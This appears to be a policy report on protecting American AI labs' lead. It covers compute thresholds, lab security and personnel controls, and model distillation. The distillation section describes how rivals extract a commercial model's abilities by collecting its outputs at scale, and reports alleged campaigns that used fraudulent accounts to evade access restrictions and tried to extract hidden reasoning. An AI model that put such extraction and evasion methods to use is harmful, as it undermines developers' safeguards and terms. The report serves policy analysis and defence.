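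*Beyond Training* reports that no current regime attaches duties to the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can be more dangerous when a user pays for hours of reasoning than it was in the developer's own quick tests, even though its training compute is the same. Barnett notes that this risk is limited if reaching a dangerous level takes a great deal of reasoning, because only large clusters could run that much, and a government might already monitor them. That would help a government that tracks chips, but not one that relies on developers' reports of training compute.

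Developers can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model that is already trained, according to work by Pistillo and Villalobos summarised in *Beyond Training*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the first training run.

### Why thresholds persist

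Gupta and Reddie argue that compute-based rules survive because they suit the way governments already enforce export controls. Agencies write those controls as numerical limits, enforce them by licensing shipments and check compliance by inspecting infrastructure. Nobody can inspect a developer's intentions in the same way. They also argue that without a clear definition of the harm a rule should prevent, officials can easily renegotiate the limits when commercial priorities change.

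This explains chip controls better than it explains thresholds for models. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from them how many operations went into a particular model. Even for DeepSeek-V3, whose design is public, published compute estimates differ by a factor of about 16. A regulator would need the developer's records, and once it had legal access to those, it could ask for test results too.

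The better practical argument for thresholds is that they apply before training. Barnett stresses that a government can't verify that a dangerous model has been deleted, because copies of the weights are easy to make and hide. If the goal is to prevent such a model, waiting for test results could be a serious mistake.

### Moving the threshold

A regulator could adjust the threshold as efficiency improves, but the right direction depends on its purpose. The threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise as fast as the largest training runs grow to keep covering only those runs. With efficiency improving 10x a year and training compute growing 5x a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to become 10²⁴ within two years for the first purpose, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ for the second.

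The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill also requires them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill's sponsors may be more worried about catching small companies, and Ball warns that a fixed threshold eventually reaches firms that can't afford to comply. An earlier federal bill was even less flexible. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

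A falling threshold also becomes harder to enforce. Barnett, who studies thresholds as part of a possible international ban on the largest training runs, argues that they work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and everything trainable below the threshold is safe. If progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, no threshold would help. He concludes that a lasting ban would need to restrict research into better methods as well as training, which would be far more intrusive than any compute threshold now in law.

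### Capability tests and company spending

Testing what models can do avoids the need to estimate their capabilities from compute. The same tests would apply whether a model became dangerous through scale, private methods or distillation. Gupta and Reddie want regulators to replace a single measure of scale with regularly updated tests of specific harmful capabilities. Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a reason to prefer such tests: "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

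Test results are uncertain too. The dispute over DeepSeek V4's lag showed that they depend heavily on which tests are used, so the choice of tests could decide whether legal duties apply to a model. A developer can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time to reason. And a regulator still has to decide which of the thousands of models released each year to test, which is the kind of sorting thresholds were meant for.

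Regulators could instead use company spending to decide which developers to cover. Ball proposes regulating frontier firms rather than individual models, including their internal models and research practices. A company's total spending on AI development includes the experiments and staff that most private methods come from. The compute for one training run leaves out nearly all of that. Auditors also check company accounts already. If methods matter more than scale, spending is the better sign of which companies might produce a dangerous model first.

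The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $10 billion on research and have no duties under the bill if it kept every model below 10²⁶ operations. Covering companies that meet either the compute or the spending threshold would close that gap.

Spending thresholds work much less well for followers. Going by Denain and Wu's estimates, Z.ai spent a little over $200 million on research compute in a year. At that rate, it would fall well short of $1 billion over three years on compute alone, even though its GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on AISI's short cyber tasks. A lower threshold would help with domestic companies of that size. If a foreign lab publishes its weights, regulators can test the model after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, but by then anyone can have a copy.

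## What can lab security and personnel controls do if the lead rests on secrets?

If American labs are ahead because of what they know, labs and governments would need to keep methods, rather than chips, from reaching rivals to protect that lead. Most ways of doing that restrict whom a lab hires, what each employee can see and where employees may work next.

### Aschenbrenner's case for security

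Aschenbrenner made the fullest argument for lab security and personnel controls in *Situational Awareness*. He expected labs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human experts in most fields, within a few years. He argued that methods needed strong protection well before weights did, because labs were already inventing the techniques behind AGI, while the weights of a 2024 model would soon be obsolete.

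He compared the labs' security to that of an ordinary startup. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, background checks were almost non-existent, and researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought such leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

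He also believed that labs could defend their secrets. Perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet them, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He modeled this on quantitative trading firms, which stay ahead for years even though an employee could destroy a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. Defending against the full effort of a foreign intelligence service would take government help, including security clearances and secure buildings.

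Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against. The German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Withholding one result can matter a great deal if a rival fails to find it independently. But unlike Fermi, AI labs usually have a product on sale that shows their methods work.

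### How methods escape

Labs' methods used to spread mainly through publication, until the leading labs stopped describing their best ones, but several other routes remain. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) warned against concentrating on distillation, which she called only one of several threats to American labs' intellectual property. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up, and stresses that their researchers are also innovative themselves.

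Researchers often carry methods to their new employers when they change jobs. Some move from rich labs to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Epoch AI notes that they also move the other way, so leaders learn from followers too. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had offered senior jobs by email to almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper.

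Conversation is even harder to control. The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their RAND study consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. That category includes spies as well as employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

Hackers have also stolen information outright. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models.

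A rival can also rediscover a method without a leak. Knowing that something is possible makes it worth a serious attempt. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did. Within seven months of Google DeepMind unveiling AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. They knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or the training techniques. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and probably used about half as much compute.

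Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. Several labs released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

These times start when the public learned of each breakthrough. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its method stayed private for longer than the copying time suggests. A follower that learns a method must still train a model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. The leader keeps improving in the meantime.

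### Did the predicted leak happen?

The 24-month period in Aschenbrenner's prediction ended in June 2026. Toner's list of known thefts doesn't confirm the prediction, because the OpenAI breach happened before Aschenbrenner wrote and Toner does not link the Mercor hackers to a Chinese lab.

A short list of known cases isn't reassuring, though, because successful spies don't announce what they took. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand account of a lab security official who was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The Gladstone AI consultants who passed on the story were baffled that anyone expected thieves to display what they had stolen.

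Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. This is indirect evidence that either the methods leaked or Chinese labs found another way to get the same benefits.

The second explanation is at least as plausible for reasoning, the clearest breakthrough of the period. DeepSeek published a description of how it trained R1. American labs also caught up with OpenAI within months, which can be explained without assuming that they stole the method. Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the important techniques, but better security might not have prevented that.

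### Why a method is harder to guard than weights

The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes. A lab can keep them on a few servers, ban copies on laptops and set an alarm for large transfers. But Toner points out that an algorithmic secret may take up only a sentence or two, which an intruder could find in an internal document or chat.

Complicated methods are easier to protect, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the transformer, for example, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A lab's own AI tools add another risk, because a coding assistant with broad access to the company's files could show an employee material from a project they aren't supposed to know about.

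Other methods are much harder to steal. A complete training pipeline can have tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would need capable engineers to get it working.

RAND's 2024 study of model weights defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted these levels to methods. The adapted levels are cumulative, and each assumes that the lab already protects its weights adequately.

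| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private AI tools for internal use |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted devices, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, monitoring of staff behaviour |
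| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Networks cut off from the internet, strict travel rules, reporting of relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Clearances, no remote work, isolated and shielded buildings, on-site housing |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and the third resembles what defence contractors do. The last two would change how a lab works and might require government help. All five are based on expert judgement rather than tests against real attackers. Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, so the study draws on more expertise about threats than about how the measures would affect a research team.

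Labs have improved their security since 2024, when Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier companies broadly at RAND's level 3, which is not meant to stop nation-states. The companies' own claims are about model weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their security would stop extremists from stealing the weights. The article disputes these assurances and notes that some of the companies didn't claim to be secure against hacker groups.

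Protection for methods is probably weaker than protection for weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges it likely to be more neglected, and *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the whole field significantly underdeveloped. A detailed standard for the top security level appeared only in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

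### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. He copied text from source files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection.

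While still at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, but he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

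On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives his fine as $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that the US sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities in October.

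Aschenbrenner had cited Ding's arrest as probably a small, visible part of a much larger Chinese espionage effort. The outcome supports his view of lab security more than his view of the attacker. If a disorganised amateur could take confidential files from Google for a year, a professional could presumably do better. But the case doesn't show that Chinese intelligence was behind the theft, or that any Chinese lab's models improved because of it.

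Secrets and scale also overlap in this case, because the files Ding took covered how to build and run large clusters rather than how to train a better model. Chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory, as Toner notes, so chip controls reduce the value of this kind of secret.

### Vetting and monitoring

Labs can check people before giving them access to sensitive work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two options: extending government security clearances to some AI researchers, or borrowing parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

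Requiring a full clearance would exclude many of the people who do the research, because the US generally grants clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the US. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at a leading conference and inferred their origins from their degrees, so the figures don't describe the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a lab that excluded everyone from China would probably lose a large part of its research team.

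Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and a policy that pushed them out would send some of them to Chinese labs with whatever secrets they remember. Toner wants careful checks on individuals and close attention to those with access, a "scalpel" rather than the "sledgehammer" of anti-immigrant measures. She warns that state employment law may discourage this intensive vetting and monitoring, and asks Congress to consider removing the obstacle.

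Monitoring would probably have done more than vetting to stop Ding. Google hired him in 2019, and his thefts began three years later, when a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him, so a background check at hiring could not have revealed either. RAND's security level 3 includes controls on copying text between applications, which might have blocked his method.

### Compartments

A lab can also divide its research so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle of protecting methods. At level 2, the lab tells only the teams that need to know. At level 3, it keeps formal lists of who may see each project. At level 4, it separates the projects with encryption, so a planted employee could steal from only one of them. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

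*AI Integrity* suggests, for example, that one team could build the filter that removes spam from training data while another builds the filter that looks for hidden messages, so that neither knows the whole recipe.

Compartments also reduce what a departing employee can pass on legally or by accident, which background checks can't do. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and someone who can't see other teams' results may repeat an experiment that has already failed, wasting compute and time. This could set the large labs back considerably, because knowing which ideas fail at scale is one of their main advantages.

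### Limits on changing jobs

California law voids almost all non-compete clauses, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in the state, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other within days. Taking documents or using a former employer's trade secrets is illegal, but a lab would struggle to prove which of a researcher's ideas were remembered from their old job.

Some other places are more permissive about non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for similar periods, long enough for much of what they know to go out of date. Californian labs can't use non-competes, one of the main protections trading firms rely on, and this weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison.

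Making departing researchers wait a year before joining a competitor would be valuable in a field where rivals copy breakthroughs within months. But a federal law allowing this would also slow the movement of researchers between American labs and make it harder to start new ones, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

### Rules on foreign staff and travel

Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if the sharing happens in California. A company may therefore need a licence to let a Chinese engineer see such technology. The rules apply only to technologies the government has listed, and most AI training methods aren't listed.

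The government could add methods to the list, but it would have to describe them clearly enough for companies to comply, without publishing the secrets it wanted to protect. A broad definition would cover much of ordinary machine learning and create a licensing problem for every lab with Chinese staff. Public information is exempt, so the rule would stop covering a method once anyone published it.

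China has limited travel by some of its AI workers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the US, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so the limits may be meant to keep people from leaving as much as to protect secrets.

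RAND's top two levels include travel restrictions for American labs too. These would reduce the chance of a foreign agency approaching or threatening a researcher abroad. They would also make the job less attractive, especially to people with family in China, so labs might have to pay more to keep staff.

### What longer secrecy is worth

Suppose a lab discovers a method that triples efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the method gives the lab a lead of 4.9 months, using the earlier conversion from ratios to months. Keeping the method secret for longer makes the lead last longer but doesn't make it larger.

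If a rival learns the method after six months and needs three more to train a model, the lab keeps its advantage for nine months. If the rival doesn't learn it until 18 months have passed, the lab keeps its advantage for 21. For a lab with a 100,000-chip training cluster, the method is equivalent to another 200,000 chips, which adds up to 150,000 chip-years over nine months and 350,000 over 21 months.

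Secrecy can also increase the size of the lead if the lab keeps finding new methods. Take a simple case in which two labs have equal compute, the leader makes all the discoveries and the follower only copies them. The follower's methods are always out of date by the same number of months, so:

lead in months = delay in months × log(yearly growth in efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

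The delay is the time that each method stays secret plus three months for training.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lead if methods stay secret for 6 months | Lead if methods stay secret for 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.7 months | 8.5 months |
| 10x | 5.3 months | 12.4 months |

These are upper limits, because real followers make discoveries too. At 3x a year, a one-year lead would require a total delay of about 30 months. Aschenbrenner guesses that secrets could be worth 10x to 100x. At 3x a year, a lab would need about two years of progress that nobody else matched to build a 10x advantage, and about four years for 100x. At 10x a year, it would need one year for 10x and two years for 100x. Rivals matched o1 within months, so labs would have to keep their methods private for much longer than OpenAI kept its reasoning methods private.

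Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argued that labs should accept a slowdown of, for example, 10%, since 90% of normal speed is better than full speed with everything stolen. In the 3x case, the leader would lose about half a month of progress a year if algorithmic progress slowed by 10%. Keeping methods secret for 18 months instead of six adds 4.9 months to the lead, so the added security would be well worth the slowdown.

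Stricter security looks like a much worse trade if rivals soon rediscover the methods anyway. If it extends secrecy from six months to eight, it adds 0.8 months to the lead, and a rival that kept its own pace would cancel that gain in less than two years. The 10% figure was also an illustration rather than a measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who largely agreed that high security is expensive but disagreed about whether it is worth it.

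Even if trading speed for security is good for the country, a single lab may refuse because it would fall behind American competitors that didn't slow down. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. *AI Integrity* likewise finds that lost productivity discourages companies from adopting many security measures. Government requirements could impose the same slowdown on every lab, though a separate study from RAND warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

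A lab can reduce the burden of security controls by protecting some methods more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between methods that outsiders can infer from a finished product, such as reasoning, and training techniques that leave no obvious trace. Once a lab releases a product that reveals the idea behind a method, strict compartments can protect only the details. Such compartments are probably more useful for protecting a data recipe or a list of failed experiments, which a rival can't learn about by using the model.

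## How does distillation get around both chip controls and secrecy?

Chip controls limit how much computing a rival can do, and lab security limits what it can learn about a leader's methods. Neither stops the leader from selling its model's answers to customers. A rival that collects enough of those answers can train its own model on them and gain some of the leader's model's abilities without having the leader's chips or methods.

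### How a lab distils a model

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described "knowledge distillation", in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible output. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of those probabilities for this to work, so a rival has to train on the text the models produce. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains the difference in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for training on that text.

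The student's developer starts with a model of its own that has finished its first broad training. It writes prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing faults in a large program, and sends them to the teacher. It collects the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher reveals, and throws out the bad ones. It then fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, by minimising:

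loss = −average of log p(teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. The loss falls as the student's output becomes more like the teacher's.

The student model then goes through reinforcement learning, which works better after fine-tuning because a model that can already solve some hard problems has more successes to learn from.

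*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two further uses of a teacher model. A developer can use it to remove errors and duplicates from training data, or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The grader needs to be strong to check whether the student has translated a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything, but not to check a sum.

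### Why both kinds of protection fail

The student's developer pays only for the teacher's answers and its own training, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the teacher's training run and the experiments that led to it. The teacher runs on chips in the American company's or its cloud provider's data centres, so the student's developer can use chips it might not be allowed to buy. Lambert thinks this is especially attractive to Chinese labs that have more money than they can spend on chips.

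The answers can be cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost a lab $2.5 million. That is about 2% of Denain and Wu's estimate of MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute outside final training runs.

Secrecy doesn't prevent distillation because the student model learns from the teacher model's outputs. The student's developer doesn't need to know how the teacher was designed or what mix of data it was trained on. A lab could meet RAND's highest security level and still pass on much of its model's ability through the product it sells.

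The student's developer gets the ability without the method, so it has to collect new answers whenever a better teacher comes out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If the developer of a student model publishes the weights, others can use that model as a teacher. Anyone who downloads it can see its full output probabilities, and no company can cut off their access. An American lab that blocks most Chinese developers may therefore gain little if one it misses releases an open-weight model.

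### How much compute it saves

The best public data come from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compared their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
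| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students needed several times less compute for their initial broad training than undistilled models with the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than undistilled models with the same MATH scores. The size of this difference is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark. The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

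Evidence from broader sets of tests points to smaller savings. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, though the mini models do much worse on some other tests.

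Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but doesn't make up for a tenfold gap. In the opening section's illustration, effective compute grew tenfold a year and a 10x compute advantage gave a lead of 12 months. If distillation saves the follower 4x, a 2.5x gap remains:

months = 12 × log(2.5) ÷ log(10) ≈ 4.8

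Distillation would cut the lead from a year to about five months. If the leader also had a private method worth 3x, its lead would be 17.7 months, and distillation would cut that by the same 7.2 months, to 10.5, because the teacher's answers reflect both the compute and the method.

The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the saving applies to training but not to experiments or serving users. American labs also distil their own larger models, so some of the gain cancels out of the ratio.

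### What a student still has to do for itself

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes little compute. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the compute goes to pretraining, which the developer has to finish beforehand, and to the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

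Reinforcement learning limits how far distillation can go, because the student has to learn mainly from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, according to Interconnects. The teacher can grade the attempts but can't generate them for the student, so the student's developer still needs the chips. The developer also needs many practice problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

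A lab does not strictly need a teacher model. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning, and the model still learned to reason, though less tidily. A lab could also hire experts to write examples, as American labs do at great expense. Both methods cost more and take longer than distillation, so a lab that lost access to its teacher models would probably slow down rather than stop.

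Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make the student model worse, and that working out how to combine one model's outputs with another's training is a research problem. He suspects that Chinese labs have become very good at this. If so, part of their skill at distillation is an algorithmic secret.

Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, but a student model can occasionally surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to Anthropic distilling Opus into Sonnet. A lab could surpass a rival's model the same way if it moved fast enough and added enough training of its own.

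Distilled models can also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. A developer can choose prompts that resemble the popular tests, and small student models tend to lose factual knowledge that those tests don't cover. This may partly explain why Chinese models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

### What the accusers have documented

American companies began making detailed public accusations in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but didn't name anyone.

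On 10 September, Anthropic published much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This time it accused seven China-based labs of distilling Claude (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*) and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

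Lambert estimated the February volumes by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Reported | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 0.15 million | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | September (may overlap with February) | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
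| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the Qwen models, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and thinks a small team there was probably experimenting. He may be right, but the volume alone doesn't prove it, since the upper estimate for those exchanges nearly matches the whole R1 dataset. He agrees that the amounts collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

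Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. This is good evidence that people at these labs used Claude heavily, although outsiders can't check the logs. It is weaker evidence that every exchange went into training, because AI developers also use Claude to write ordinary code.

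OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI dates the earliest activity it found to the first week of July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 within about two weeks of that activity, so this campaign can't have contributed much to the model.

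### What they have only asserted

In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

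The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but a lab can put great effort into something that gives it only a modest gain. They also write that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, in which case the dates are wrong. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

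They claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to a commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, US officials had already accused Moonshot, soon after K3's release, of building the model on American intellectual property. Anthropic has reported one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, which gives the claim some support.

But Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. That was enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a nearly finished model, but far too little to train a model of K3's size from scratch. If the claim is true, Fable 5 probably improved some of K3's skills late in its training. Earlier Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also list, could have contributed more.

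Measuring the gain from distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese labs' models nor their data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It mainly argues that well-run companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't keep distilling if it didn't help. That is a persuasive argument that there is some gain, but not that the gain is large, because distillation is cheap enough to be worth doing even for a small one.

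A little independent evidence comes from researchers who compare which words and phrases different models overuse. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this deserves, since similar styles can have other causes. Distillation has probably helped several Chinese labs, but Lambert thinks it isn't a crucial factor in their post-training. No public evidence establishes that it is the main reason they keep up.

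The accusers also have commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese models that cost much less, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for the chip controls it already supported. It claimed that distillation makes Chinese progress look like proof that the controls have failed, and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips anyway. The second claim holds for training the student model but much less for collecting the answers, which the teacher model generates on American companies' chips.

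### The Chinese and open-model replies

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a detailed Chinese reply, points out that researchers everywhere train on stronger models' outputs, as the American teams behind the early chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna did. It also accuses American companies of a double standard. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and didn't say so at first.

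The Cursor comparison is weak because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids using Claude to train competing models and doesn't sell access in China. The point about books is stronger, but it bears on whether American labs are entitled to complain, not on how much their rivals gain from distillation.

Fudan's researchers also argue that distillation can't explain Chinese advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's ways of using less memory. They are right, because a teacher model's answers don't reveal its architecture. But they concede that an American crackdown could suddenly raise the cost of the later stages of training and leave Chinese labs short of good synthetic data, which suggests that distillation does help those labs.

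The American companies disagree. After K3's release, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others signed a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI added its name days later. The signatories rejected the charge that Moonshot had built K3 on stolen material. They asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, and to address misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies can run capable models.

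### What companies can do

A single prompt rarely reveals distillation, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts that target the same skill. It has also tightened identity checks for universities, start-ups and security researchers. OpenAI now closes between thousands and tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). That count doesn't show how much data the account owners had already collected.

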